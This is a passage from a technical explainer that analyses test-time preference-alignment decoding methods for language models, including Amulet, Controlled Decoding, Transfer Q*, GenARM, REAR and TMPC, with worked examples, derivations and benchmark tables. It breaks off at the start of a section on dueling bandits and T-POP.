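The constant again makes the probabilities add up to 1. Apart from the utilities, the right-hand side is a weighted average of the starting log-probabilities and the current ones. With the published settings, the current policy has a weight of 1/21 in the first update and 1/1,181 in the fifty-ninth, so the proximal term has very little influence.

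We can work through the first update for the prefix "Low temperatures". The probabilities of "significantly", "can" and "reduce" are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in π_base, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in π_pref. The utilities are twice the log-ratios: −0.36, 0 and 1.39. Since π_t is still π₁, the update multiplies each probability in π₁ by *e* to the power of 10/21 times its utility, which gives 0.420, 0.300 and 0.387. Rescaling these values to sum to 1 gives probabilities of 0.38, 0.27 and 0.35.

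### Sixty rounds and one number

Those probabilities nearly equal the ones from the amplification formula at c = 1 (0.37, 0.27 and 0.36). Every policy in Amulet's loop belongs to the amplification family. Zhang and colleagues don't state this, but it follows from their published equations with a little algebra.

Suppose that every policy up to round t has the form

log πᵢ(a) = log π₁(a) + cᵢ·d(a) + constant

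where d is the log-ratio signal, log π₁ − log π_base. This is true of the first policy, with c₁ = 0. The utility in round i is then α·(1 + cᵢ)·d(a) plus a constant. Putting this into the update gives

log π_(t+1)(a) = log π₁(a) + c_(t+1)·d(a) + constant, with c_(t+1) = [ ηα·Σᵢ(1 + cᵢ) + c_t ] / (tλη + 1)

So the next policy has the same form, and by induction so do all the later ones. The formula for c contains only α, λ, η and the round number, so the loop computes one number, which is the same for every token, prompt, prefix and user.

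With the published settings, c₂ is 20/21, or 0.95, and c₃ is 1.46. When α equals λ, each round adds about 1/t to c, so the early rounds contribute the most.

| T | c | "significantly" | "can" | "reduce" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (π_pref) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 2.80 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 3.52 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| 60 | 4.63 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
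| 100 | 5.15 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.93 |

At T = 60, Amulet's final distribution is π_pref·exp(4.63·d)/Z. One KL-penalised step gives the same distribution if the reward is d, the reference is π_pref and β is 1/4.63, or about 0.22. A programmer could therefore compute 4.63 once in advance and replace the loop with one multiplication and one addition per vocabulary entry, without changing the output except for rounding errors.

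This makes Amulet steer much more strongly than you would expect from its settings. If the utility stayed at its first-round value, α·d, the loop would settle at c = α/λ, which is 1 with the published settings. The other 3.63 comes from recomputing the utility. As the policy moves away from π_base, the log-ratio between them grows, which raises the utility of moving further. The penalty in step 3 opposes this movement, but its weight stays the same.

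The size of c matters most for rare tokens. At c = 4.63, the odd fourth token in the previous section's example would get nearly all the probability. Amulet's published algorithm has no plausibility threshold to exclude it. Since Amulet's answers mostly scored well, such tokens may be uncommon in practice, or the software may contain a safeguard that the paper doesn't describe.

*REAR*, a later paper, combines the probabilities in the same way. It scores each token by (1 − λ)·log π_base + λ·log π_pref, which equals log π_pref + (λ − 1)·d, so its λ is c + 1. It derives this score without a loop and treats the weight as a setting. *REAR* sums the scores to choose among sampled responses rather than drawing tokens from the amplified distribution, so its usual setting of λ = 20 doesn't have the effect that c = 19 would have in Amulet.

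The reduction depends on the choice of utility. Zhang and colleagues present Amulet as a general framework and suggest that the utility could instead come from human interaction or environment feedback. No fixed c can reproduce a loop that receives a new reaction from the user in every round. But nobody could supply sixty reactions per token, so such a method would have to learn over whole responses.

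### What each setting does

If α is smaller than λ, c approaches α/(λ − α) as T grows, so α = 1 and λ = 2 give a limit of 1. If α equals λ, as in the published settings, c grows without limit, but only roughly as the logarithm of T, and would take about 13,000 rounds to reach 10. If α is larger than λ, c grows as a power of T. The following values are for T = 60 and η = 10.

| α, with λ = 2 | c | | λ, with α = 2 | c |
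|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | | 1 | 112 |
| 2 | 4.6 | | 2 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 23 | | 3 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 115 | | 4 | 0.9 |

Zhang and colleagues varied α and λ separately from 1 to 10, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the Truthful QA questions and a preference for creative answers. In both cases, scores rose quickly up to a value of 2, fell between 2 and 4, and then levelled off. This similarity makes sense if only c matters and the best c is somewhere near 5, but it would be odd if α and λ were independent controls with opposite effects. Raising α from 2 to 4 makes c far too high, and raising λ over the same range makes it too low. The α curve levels off because at c = 115 nearly all the probability is already on the token with the largest log-ratio. The λ curve levels off because a large λ leaves a distribution close to that of ordinary prompting.

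The results for the learning rate don't fit as well. With the other settings at their final values, raising η from 2 to 20 changes c only from 4.53 to 4.65, so it should make almost no difference to the score. Zhang and colleagues report that the score rose sharply, declined slowly and then stabilised as η increased, and they chose η = 10 because they saw a turning point there. The sharp rise would be easy to explain if it began at η = 0, where the method does nothing. Otherwise, either the scores are noisy or the software differs from the published update.

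The results change with the number of rounds as the formula predicts. Zhang and colleagues tried 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 rounds with all four models. The largest improvement came in the first 20 rounds, as c rose from 0 to 3.52. The next 80 rounds add only 1.63 to c. Most runs did best between 40 and 80 rounds, where c is between 4.2 and 4.9, and too many rounds made the results worse. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the loop was over-fitting the utility, which only approximates the user's real preference. OPAD showed the same over-optimisation at c = 2, but in Amulet it begins at a much larger c.

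A weaker signal could explain the difference. Amulet's preference prompts are single sentences, such as "Your answer should be concise as much as possible", and some of them barely affect the model. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding the sentence about creativity raised the average score from 0.33 to 0.34. The role-play principles in OPAD's β test probably change the probabilities far more. If one prompt produces log-ratios a third as large as another's, it needs three times the c to change the logits by the same amount. A value of c that works for one preference prompt may therefore be too large for a more forceful one, and Amulet cannot detect this because it uses the same c for both.

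### The convergence proof

Zhang and colleagues also offer a proof that the loop converges to an optimal policy π* at a linear rate, meaning that the remaining divergence shrinks by at least a fixed proportion in every round:

D_KL(π* ‖ π_(t+1)) ≤ (1 − ηλ − η)ᵗ · D_KL(π* ‖ π₁)

The proof uses the utility with α = 1 and requires 1 − ηλ − η to lie between 0 and 1, so η(λ + 1) must be below 1. The experiments use α = 2, λ = 2 and a learning rate of η = 10. With these values of λ and η, 1 − ηλ − η would be −29 and the inequality would be uninformative. To meet the condition with λ = 2, η would have to be below 1/3.

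With α = λ, there is also no π* to converge to. The proof defines π* as the policy that is best when the utility is computed from π* itself. In terms of c, this means c = α(1 + c)/λ, which has the solution c = α/(λ − α) if α < λ and no solution if α = λ. With the published settings, T therefore controls the strength of the adjustment, and stopping at T = 60 is a choice of how strong to make it.

Even when the condition holds, the published update converges more slowly than the stated rate. With α = 1, λ = 2 and η = 0.1, η(λ + 1) is 0.3 and the policy does converge, with c approaching 1. According to the bound, less than 3% of the original divergence should remain after ten updates, because 0.7¹⁰ is about 0.028. But the recursion gives c = 0.70 after ten updates, which leaves about 10% of the divergence in the three-token example. The gap then widens, because the distance between c and its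 limit shrinks only in proportion to 1/√t.

The error seems to come from a step that treats the following sum as never positive:

Σₐ ( π*(a) − π_(t+1)(a) )·( log π*(a) − log π_(t+1)(a) )

This sum equals D_KL(π* ‖ π_(t+1)) + D_KL(π_(t+1) ‖ π*), so it can't be negative. In Amulet, a token's utility rises with its probability. An inequality like the one in the proof would be reasonable if options instead became less valuable as the policy chose them more often, as roads do when they get congested.

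None of this prevents Amulet from working, because the update is correct and c is finite after any fixed number of rounds. Even a valid proof wouldn't establish whether the user likes the answer. The π* in the proof is the best policy for a utility built from the model's own probabilities, so if the preference prompt moves those probabilities in the wrong direction, the loop converges to the wrong policy.

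### How well it works

Zhang and colleagues tested Amulet on Mistral-7B-Instruct, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat. They used 1,236 questions from HelpSteer, 811 from Truthful QA, 3,845 from UltraChat and 548 from the personal-preference dataset of Gao and colleagues. In the main experiments, the preference was for creative, verbose, concise or uplifting answers, which gave 64 combinations of model, question set and preference.

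The Amulet paper compares the method with the model's ordinary answers, the preference prompt alone, Linear Alignment and beam search, which develops several partial answers in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. ArmoRM-8B, a trained reward model, scored each answer for how well it followed instructions. Amulet had the highest average score in 75% of the settings, Linear Alignment in 20%, beam search in 3%, the preference prompt alone in 2% and the ordinary answers in none.

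A lead of 0.01 counts the same as a lead of 0.16 in these percentages, so the scores are more informative. Each cell below lists the average scores over the four question sets for the preference prompt alone, Linear Alignment and Amulet, in that order.

| Model | Creative | Verbose | Concise | Uplifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.33 / 0.37 / 0.40 | 0.30 / 0.32 / 0.31 | 0.45 / 0.52 / 0.51 | 0.38 / 0.43 / 0.44 |
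| Qwen2-7B | 0.34 / 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.32 / 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.39 / 0.42 / 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 / 0.43 / 0.56 | 0.31 / 0.35 / 0.44 | 0.42 / 0.51 / 0.57 | 0.39 / 0.45 / 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.33 / 0.37 / 0.41 | 0.29 / 0.30 / 0.32 | 0.40 / 0.47 / 0.50 | 0.38 / 0.41 / 0.44 |

Most of Amulet's advantage comes from its results with Llama-3.1-8B. Amulet came first in all 16 settings with that model, and its averages were 0.06 to 0.13 higher than Linear Alignment's. With the other three models, the difference ranged from −0.02 to 0.04. Amulet came first in 75% of the settings with Llama-2, 69% with Mistral and 56% with Qwen2.

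Amulet did best on creative answers, where it came first in 15 of 16 settings. It came first in 13 settings for uplifting answers, 12 for concise ones and 8 for verbose ones. Qwen2 averaged 0.30 when it was asked for verbose answers and the request was amplified, slightly below the 0.31 it scored without being asked. One of the verbose answers that Zhang and colleagues print, from Llama-3.1, contains the non-word "unwavelmable", the kind of damage we would expect if c were too large.

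Amulet's results were weaker for four further preferences (sycophantic, formal, pleasant and complex). Amulet came first in 58% of those settings and Linear Alignment in 33%. When the preference was for complex answers, Qwen2 averaged 0.38 with no preference prompt, 0.40 with the prompt alone and 0.36 with Amulet.

Linear Alignment's c changes from prefix to prefix, while Amulet's is constant. Amulet may score higher than Linear Alignment because a constant c is better, since it barely changes the distribution where the preference prompt had little effect. Amulet may also just amplify the prompt's effect more strongly on average. Varying Linear Alignment's step size over a wide range could separate these explanations. Zhang and colleagues also don't compare the loop with a single amplification step. If the software follows the published equations, such a step at c = 4.63 would match Amulet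 exactly.

GPT-4o judged Amulet more favourably than the reward model did. It was given a question, the preference and two answers, and had to choose one answer or declare a tie. On the personal-preference questions, Amulet's answers won more often than they lost against every alternative. Averaged over the four preferences, Amulet beat Linear Alignment in 62.2% of comparisons with Qwen2, although the reward model had scored the two methods almost equally. Amulet's weakest result on these questions was for concise answers from Llama-2, with 47% wins and 21% ties. GPT-4o ranked concise last among the preferences, whereas the reward model ranked verbose last.

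### Larger and smaller models

Zhang and colleagues ran the personal-preference questions on four more models. Amulet had the highest score for all four preferences with Llama-2-13B-Chat and Llama-2-70B-Chat. With two very small models, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, it had the highest score in four of the eight combinations of model and preference. The preference prompt alone scored at least as high as Amulet for creative and verbose answers from Qwen2-0.5B, possibly because the smallest model responds to those words in ways that aren't worth amplifying.

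These results also bear on the dispute about whether larger models gain more or less from amplification. Within the Llama-2 family, which dates from 2023, size makes little difference. For concise answers, Amulet improved on the preference prompt by 0.12 with the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.16 with the 13-billion one and 0.11 with the 70-billion one. For creative answers, the gains were 0.12, 0.15 and 0.10.

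### Time per token

Zhang and colleagues measured generation speed with Llama-2-7B-Chat on a single consumer graphics card.

| Method | Milliseconds per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 21.3 |
| Preference prompt | 21.5 |
| Linear Alignment | 101.3 |
| Amulet, T = 1 | 101.7 |
| Amulet, T = 60 | 112.8 |
| RAIN | 1,932.5 |

Amulet is much faster than RAIN, in which the model repeatedly evaluates and revises its own output, but takes about five times as long as ordinary generation. The loop accounts for very little of the extra time, since its 59 updates add 11 milliseconds, or about 0.2 each. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the rest to software, because ordinary generation used an optimised library while Amulet and Linear Alignment did not. Amulet has to run the model a second time, but that run shouldn't take four times as long as the first.

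The loop may slow decoding more in other setups. *REAR* ran the published Amulet software at its default settings, with 60 iterations, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. An answer took 18.3 seconds on average, compared with 6.2 for Linear Alignment and 0.2 for greedy decoding. Part of the gap with greedy decoding comes from vLLM, the much faster engine it ran on. But Linear Alignment ran on the same software as Amulet and was three times as fast, whereas Zhang and colleagues found a difference of only 11%.

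Qwen2.5's vocabulary is almost five times as large as Llama-2's, so each update processes more entries. Differences in answer length could also contribute. If the loop is responsible, replacing it with the precomputed value of c would save about two thirds of the time without changing the answers.

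## Taking the rest of the response into account

OPAD, Linear Alignment and Amulet adjust the next token without estimating its long-run value Q, so they can favour a full stop over a comma that would have led to a better answer. If a reward function for complete responses is available, there are at least three ways to estimate Q.

### Estimating the long-run value from a known reward

Controlled Decoding trains a second model, called a prefix scorer, to predict the final reward of an unfinished response. Mudgal and colleagues give two ways to train it. In the first, the base model writes complete responses, the reward function scores them, and the scorer learns to predict each response's final reward from each of its prefixes. Many responses share the same early prefixes, so the scorer minimizes its squared error by predicting their average reward. In the second, the scorer's target for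 a prefix is its own prediction one token later, averaged over the base model's next-token probabilities. The actual reward is the target only at the end of the response. The second method can learn from text that the base model didn't write.

At each token, one pass through the scorer gives a prediction for every candidate, and these predictions replace Q in the KL-penalised formula. A blockwise version instead samples several continuations of, say, 32 tokens and keeps the one with the highest prediction. When the reward was the length of the response, choosing among six blocks at a time did about as well as best-of-50. When the reward measured helpfulness and harmlessness, adjusting single tokens helped little, choosing among blocks helped much more, and best-of-N did best. The scorers may have been too inaccurate to guide the choice of single tokens. They picked the answer that people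 preferred in 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model they had learned from.

Small errors also have more chances to do damage in a long response. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) describes this as a folklore principle in many areas of machine learning. It proves that occasionally erasing tokens and trying again can limit the damage, at least under one mathematical model of scorer errors.

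Transfer Q* needs no scorer, because it borrows a model that developers have already aligned, for example with DPO. For each token, Chakraborty and colleagues follow these steps:

1. Sample ten candidate tokens from the aligned model.
2. Let the aligned model finish the response once after each candidate.
3. Score the finished responses with the reward function.
4. Use the scores as Q in the KL-penalised formula, with the aligned model as the reference and α in place of β, and draw a token.

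The aligned model is already aligned to the reward, so its completions are a better guide than the base model's to what later steering can achieve. One completion per candidate still gives a noisy estimate. If the available model is aligned to a different reward from the one the user needs, Chakraborty and colleagues reweight its completions by *e* to the power of the difference between the two rewards divided by β. With a difference of 2 and β at 0.1, the weight before rescaling is about 485 million, so a few completions could dominate the estimate.

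Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that Transfer Q* falls short of the best possible reward by at most β times the divergence of the best policy from the original model, minus a nonnegative correction. But the best policy is defined without a KL penalty, so it puts all its probability on the best response. If the original model gives each token of a 100-token best response a probability of 0.5, the divergence is about 69. At β = 0.1, the bound on the shortfall is then 6.9 minus the correction, so the guarantee is weak if good and bad answers differ by only one or two units of reward.

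GenARM doesn't need the completions or the separate value estimate. Xu and colleagues define the reward of a response as the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities under a second language model, π_r. They train π_r on ordinary pairs of answers so that the preferred answer gets the higher total. To pick each token, the software multiplies π_base by π_r^(1/β) and rescales the result so the probabilities sum to 1.

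A perfectly trained π_r gives each complete response a probability that rises exponentially with its reward. A token's probability under π_r then depends on every response that could follow, so GenARM takes the rest of the response into account. However, it counts all strings of tokens equally, including gibberish, whereas the correct long-run value weights them by how likely the base model is to generate them.

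| | Needed in advance | Extra work per token |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled Decoding | A reward for complete responses and a trained prefix scorer | One pass through the scorer |
| Transfer Q* | A reward for complete responses and an aligned model | Ten completions, each scored |
| GenARM | A token scorer trained on pairs of answers | One pass through the scorer |

Xu and colleagues timed two of these methods on 128-token responses. GenARM took 7.3 seconds and Transfer Q* took 130.5 seconds, even though the software cut each completion to 20 tokens. GPT-4 rated GenARM's answer better in 66% of comparisons and Transfer Q*'s better in 28%.

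The two groups got different results when they compared Transfer Q* with a DPO-trained model. In Chakraborty and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 rated Transfer Q*'s answers at least as highly as the DPO model's in 70% to 77% of cases. In Xu and colleagues' test, Transfer Q* won 31% of comparisons and lost 64%. The groups used different models, and Transfer Q* probably depends heavily on how good the model it borrows is.

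### When nobody has a reward function for this user

All three methods need a way to score a complete response for the user, or enough examples to learn one. For a few preferences, a programmer can write the scoring function. Mudgal and colleagues computed their length reward from the number of tokens, and reversing its sign would give a usable reward for "Be concise". It is much harder to write one for "Explain this to my father, who hates being lectured."

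Training a token scorer for one person is slow mainly because the preference data takes so long to collect. Xu and colleagues trained GenARM's scorer in about three and a half hours, but no user will compare thousands of pairs of answers first. A general reward model is available immediately and would improve the forecast of how the response will end, but it would score that ending by its labellers' pooled preferences instead of the user's.

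However, a stated preference does provide a reward for a complete response, which is the sum of its tokens' log-ratio signals. The question is how to use that sum when choosing each token.

### Normalising once or at every token

The KL-penalised formula for whole responses normalises the probabilities once, after weighting every possible response. OPAD, Amulet and GenARM normalise them at every token, which gives a different distribution.

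Suppose a user asks whether to replace a five-year-old battery and adds "Be concise", and only three answers are possible. The last two columns show the result of amplifying the preference with c = 1.

| Answer | π_base | π_pref | Normalising at every token | Normalising once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes." | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| "Probably", then a short reason | 0.25 | 0.405 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
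| "Probably", then a long list | 0.25 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.006 |

The preference prompt raises the probability of "Yes" as the first word from 0.5 to 0.55, so adjusting one token at a time favours "Yes". But after "Probably", the prompt raises the probability of the short reason from 0.5 to 0.9. With c = 1, the weights of the two continuations add up to 0.9·(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·(0.1/0.5) = 1.64. Normalising at every token divides by this total, so the total doesn't affect the choice of first word. Normalising once, over whole responses, multiplies the weight of "Probably" by 1.64.

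In general, the bonus for a prefix is the average of *e*^(c × total later signal) over all the ways π_pref might continue. This is another form of the long-run value. At c = 0 the bonus is always 1, so ordinary prompting loses nothing by working token by token, but there is a loss when software amplifies the preference.

*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves the corresponding result for raising a model's probabilities to a power. Normalising once and normalising at every token agree only if the product of the per-token totals is the same for every response. Karan and Du's *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes how, in that setting, normalising once favours tokens with a few very likely continuations, while normalising at every token favours tokens with many unlikely ones.

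Exact correction is impractical because it requires a sum over all possible completions (*Scalable Power Sampling*, 2026). *Power-SMC* (2026) instead draws tokens from an adjusted distribution and weights each partial response to correct for the per-token normalisation. In the battery example, the weight of a partial response that starts with "Probably" would be multiplied by 1.64.

Users may not prefer the corrected distribution. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) reports that normalising once over the whole sequence made text more repetitive, and suggests that moderate distortion from per-token normalisation may help. Optimising the proxy more accurately can also move probability away from the most concise answer. In the battery example, that answer is "Yes.", but the short reason has the higher total signal (0.48 against 0.10) because it is stronger evidence that the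 user asked for brevity.

### REAR: scoring complete responses

REAR avoids per-token normalisation because it chooses among complete responses sampled from π_pref. *REAR* derives its score by splitting the model's reward into one part for answering the question and another for satisfying the preference.

The derivation starts from the relation between a reward and its best policy. The reward here includes the pull toward the reference model's own habits, so a bonus for entropy (spreading out the probabilities) replaces the KL penalty. The best policy then satisfies

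r(s, a) = β·log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s + a)

where V is the value of a prefix and s + a is the prefix with token a added. The argument continues as follows:

1. Assume that π_base is the best policy for a question reward, r₀. The relation then gives r₀ = β·log π_base plus a difference of V terms.
2. Assume that π_pref is the best policy for a combined reward, r₀ + α·r_p, where r_p is the preference reward and α is the weight the model already gives it. The relation gives this sum as β·log π_pref plus another difference of V terms.
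3. Subtract the first equation from the second. This gives α·r_p = β·d plus V terms.
4. Replace α with a chosen weight α̂, and call the ratio α̂/α λ. The new reward is β·[ (1 − λ)·log π_base + λ·log π_pref ] plus V terms.
5. Add up the rewards of all the tokens in a response. Each V term cancels against one from the next token, leaving a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt.

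Dropping that constant and dividing by β gives the score of a response y:

S(y) = Σₜ [ (1 − λ)·log π_base(yₜ) + λ·log π_pref(yₜ) ]

At λ = 1, this score is the response's ordinary log-probability with the preference in the prompt. At the default of λ = 20, it is that log-probability plus 19 times the total signal. Of the three battery answers, "Yes." then scores about 1.2, the short reason 8.3 and the long list −36.

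For best-of-N, the software samples 16 responses and returns the one with the highest score. It has the log-probabilities under π_pref from generating the responses, and gets those under π_base from one pass over each finished response, which is fast because the model can process all the tokens at once. Absurd tokens are also less of a danger than in Amulet, because a token with probability 0.001 under π_pref will rarely appear in any of the 16 responses, however large its log-ratio.

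The tree search, called Diverse Verifier Tree Search, works in steps that end at line breaks. It keeps four branches, generates four continuations of each, and uses the score to decide which to extend. It generates about as much text as best-of-16 but can abandon a bad opening early. The score is less well justified for unfinished responses, because it counts the signals so far and ignores what may come later, so it leaves out the bonus that per-token normalisation also omits. Each step does at least add a line of text to score, which is longer than a token.

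The score also isn't divided by response length. Under π_pref, the average signal at each token is the KL divergence from π_base, which can't be negative, so longer responses tend to have higher totals. This could favour long answers even when the preference has nothing to do with length.

### What the split assumes

The split exists for any pair of policies, so finding one is not a discovery about the model. *From r to Q* showed that every language model is optimal for some reward, and *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that, under an entropy bonus, a multiple of the policy's log-probability is always one such reward. We can therefore always call the difference between the rewards for π_pref and π_base a preference reward.

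Suppose a badly trained model gives longer answers when the user writes "Be concise". The derivation still holds, but r_p now rewards length, and λ = 20 selects some of the longest answers. The weight α has no independent meaning, because doubling r_p and halving α leaves everything else unchanged. The method depends on r_p agreeing with the user's latent reward, and the algebra can't establish that agreement.

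Observing the model more closely wouldn't settle this. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't identify the reward. They show that the reward can be recovered, up to a constant, from behaviour under two different discount factors (how much later rewards count) or in sufficiently different environments. REAR has neither, and even if it did, the recovered reward would be the model's, not the user's.

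The derivation is still useful because it shows why the log-ratios should be added over a complete response and gives λ a clear meaning. Experiments are needed to show that r_p tracks something people want. In one experiment, *REAR* varied the preference text on 500 mathematics problems. Greedy decoding without preference text solved 74.6%. Best-of-16 solved 82.6% with a detailed instruction to be rigorous and double-check, 81.8% with "Solve this math problem step by step", and 74.8% with an instruction to be a creative fiction writer. The signal therefore helped only when the text suited the task, although mathematical correctness is a much easier target than one person's taste.

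### Results for stated and implied preferences

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Three of the tests come from PrefEval, a benchmark of conversations in which users reveal preferences. In the explicit test, the user states the preference. In the implicit preference test, the model has to infer it. In the implicit choice test, the model picks the best of four responses. Multifaceted Bench has a separate marking scheme for each request, and Ping-Pong tests role-play. GPT-4.1 judged all the written answers. "Self-judged" in the table means best-of-16 with Qwen choosing the best answer.

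| Test | Greedy | Linear Alignment | Amulet | Self-judged | REAR, best-of-16 | REAR, tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrefEval, explicit preference | 67.0 | 64.2 | 68.5 | 69.0 | 74.1 | 77.7 |
| PrefEval, implicit choice | 71.5 | 78.0 | 70.4 | 74.7 | 78.2 | 78.6 |
| PrefEval, implicit preference | 12.0 | 12.8 | 13.1 | 12.9 | 16.2 | 19.1 |
| Multifaceted Bench | 75.3 | 75.6 | 75.4 | 76.1 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
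| Ping-Pong (role-play) | 2.97 | 3.01 | 2.87 | 3.01 | 3.07 | 3.03 |

REAR's clearest gains are on explicit preferences. The fairest comparison is with self-judged best-of-16, which also generates 16 answers and scores 5.1 points lower than REAR's version. Amulet and Linear Alignment produce only one answer each, so part of REAR's lead over them may come from choosing among 16. On Multifaceted Bench, all methods score within 1.5 points of each other. The gain on implicit preferences is large in relative terms, but a score of 19.1 means the model still usually missed what the user wanted.

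Amulet and Linear Alignment do much worse here than in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, and Amulet falls below greedy decoding on two of the five tests. The kind of preference may be one reason. A request for concise or creative answers affects words throughout a response. In *REAR*'s example, a user who dislikes games wants enjoyable ways to study maths, and that dislike matters mainly when the model decides what to suggest. Amplifying the signal at the remaining tokens then adds risk with little benefit. Amulet's fixed c of 4.63 may also not suit these prompts.

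REAR also worked with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On explicit preferences, greedy decoding scored 74.6, best-of-16 scored 78.4 and tree search scored 86.4. With Qwen, best-of-16 did better on three of four tasks when guided by REAR than when guided by Skywork-Reward-Llama-8B, a general reward model of similar size. This supports the idea that a rough signal about a particular user can be more useful than an accurate one about people in general.

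An answer took 2.8 seconds with best-of-16 and 9.6 with tree search, against Amulet's 18.3 on slower software.

### Long conversations and the choice of λ

All the methods tested on long conversations did badly once other conversation separated the preference from the question. These are the scores for explicit preferences:

| Turns in between | Greedy | REAR, best-of-16 | REAR, tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
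| 0 | 67.0 | 74.1 | 77.7 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 29.9 | 33.4 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 18.3 | 20.7 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 14.8 | 16.6 |
| 50 | 4.2 | 7.0 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 7.2 |

After five turns, REAR more than doubles the greedy score, so the preference still has some effect on the model's probabilities even when it rarely shows in the answer. After 100 turns, or about 16,000 tokens, little of that effect remains to amplify. Repeating the preference just before the question may be a simpler remedy. The software already has to identify the text that states the preference, because it leaves that text out to compute π_base.

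The effect of λ depends on the task and the search method:

| PrefEval test and method | λ = 3 | λ = 10 | λ = 20 | λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, best-of-16 | 71.9 | 72.3 | 74.1 | 71.4 |
| Explicit, tree search | 77.4 | 76.4 | 76.3 | 75.1 |
| Implicit preference, best-of-16 | 14.6 | 15.1 | 15.4 | 16.2 |
| Implicit preference, tree search | 14.7 | 17.4 | 19.1 | 18.1 |

The default λ of 20 is reasonable, but some of the best results used other values. Tree search scored 77.7 on explicit preferences with λ = 3 and 3.03 on role-play with λ = 1. At λ = 1 the score is the log-probability under π_pref, so amplification can't explain the role-play gain. To check for tuning on the test data, *REAR* chose λ on a separate fifth of the data for eight combinations of method and task, and selected 20 in seven of them.

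As λ rises, answers follow the preference more closely but become less helpful. OPAD showed the same trade-off when its amplification increased. Choosing among sampled responses makes the trade-off milder, because even at the highest λ the chosen answer is one the model wrote without amplification.

### Planning over longer stretches

Tree search with REAR judges a line at a time. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control* that the size of the step matters. If each step is a single token, it is hard to tell which of several hundred choices made a response good or bad, but if each step is a whole response, there are too many possible rewrites to search. Their method, TMPC, works with pieces of text longer than a token and shorter than a response. It borrows from model predictive control, an engineering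 technique in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out part of the plan and then plans again.

For long answers, TMPC works like this:

1. Write a first response, then three more complete attempts.
2. Divide the attempts into segments, such as groups of sentences, and score each segment with a reward model.
3. Store the best segments that pass a threshold.
4. Write three new attempts with the stored segments in the prompt, so that the model can build on them.
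5. Repeat until there have been three rounds, or ten responses in all.

The segments don't need fixed boundaries, because the software identifies the good ones after the model has written them. In programming tasks, a segment can be any change that makes the code pass another test.

Wang and colleagues tested TMPC with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on translating passages of Chinese literature up to 1,024 tokens long. The scores come from an automatic measure of translation quality, and higher is better.

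| Method | Into English | Into Russian | Into German |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 84.4 | 86.3 | 89.0 |
| ARGS | 64.0 | 43.0 | 52.0 |
| GenARM | 61.2 | 55.7 | 61.0 |
| Best-of-60 | 91.0 | 84.9 | 82.7 |
| TMPC | 94.6 | 91.5 | 91.7 |

Both methods that steer every token made the translations much worse. With GenARM, about 35% of sentences in the English test had no counterpart in the other language, compared with 10% without steering, so the model was leaving out or inventing material. In Xu and colleagues' tests, GenARM had matched DPO on responses of up to 128 tokens. Its errors probably built up more over the longer passages. However, a rival group ran the translation comparison and may not have found GenARM's best settings.

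On long conversational answers, TMPC's average reward rose from 4.36 after one round to 4.60 after three. With a less accurate reward model, the average after three rounds fell to 4.33. On 500 short Python problems, TMPC solved 61%, compared with 48% for a method that repeatedly rewrites the whole program in response to written criticism. TMPC is slow, taking 108 seconds to produce a long answer that takes 8 seconds without steering.

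TMPC still needs a way to score segments, which in these tests was either a reward model trained on about 6,000 pairs of answers or the results of running the code. For a user who has stated a preference, REAR's score could be used instead, since it can rate a segment without training. Neither paper tests this combination. REAR's bias toward length could matter more here, because longer segments would have an advantage each time TMPC selects what to store.

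## Learning the reward from a user's choices

The methods so far need someone to specify the preference, either as a reward function or as a sentence in the prompt. A user who finds a chatbot's answers irritating may not know whether the cause is the length, the tone or the bullet points. The user can still choose between two answers, though, and software can fit a reward to those choices.

A single user might put up with a few dozen choices, so it matters which pairs the software shows.

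### Dueling bandits

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only that option's payoff. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two options and sees only which one the user prefers. It has to give the user good answers while it is still learning what they prefer, and these aims can conflict. The two answers it rates highest are probably both decent, but they may be so alike that the user's choice provides little information. A very different second answer would provide more, but the user may have to read something useless.

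*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) measures the user's loss with "strong regret", which adds up how far both displayed answers fall short of the best one available. If the best answer is worth 1 to the user and the software shows answers worth 0.9 and 0.6, the regret for that round is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5.

A common strategy is to be optimistic about uncertain rewards. The first answer is the one that looks best now, and the second is one whose reward could still turn out to be very high. If the second answer is good, the user benefits. If it isn't, the user's choice corrects the learner's overestimate.

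### T-POP, step by step

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T-POP*, apply this strategy to every token. T-POP starts with no information about the user. Its reward r is a small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. A separate model turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the network turns that list into a single score. Each round has six steps:

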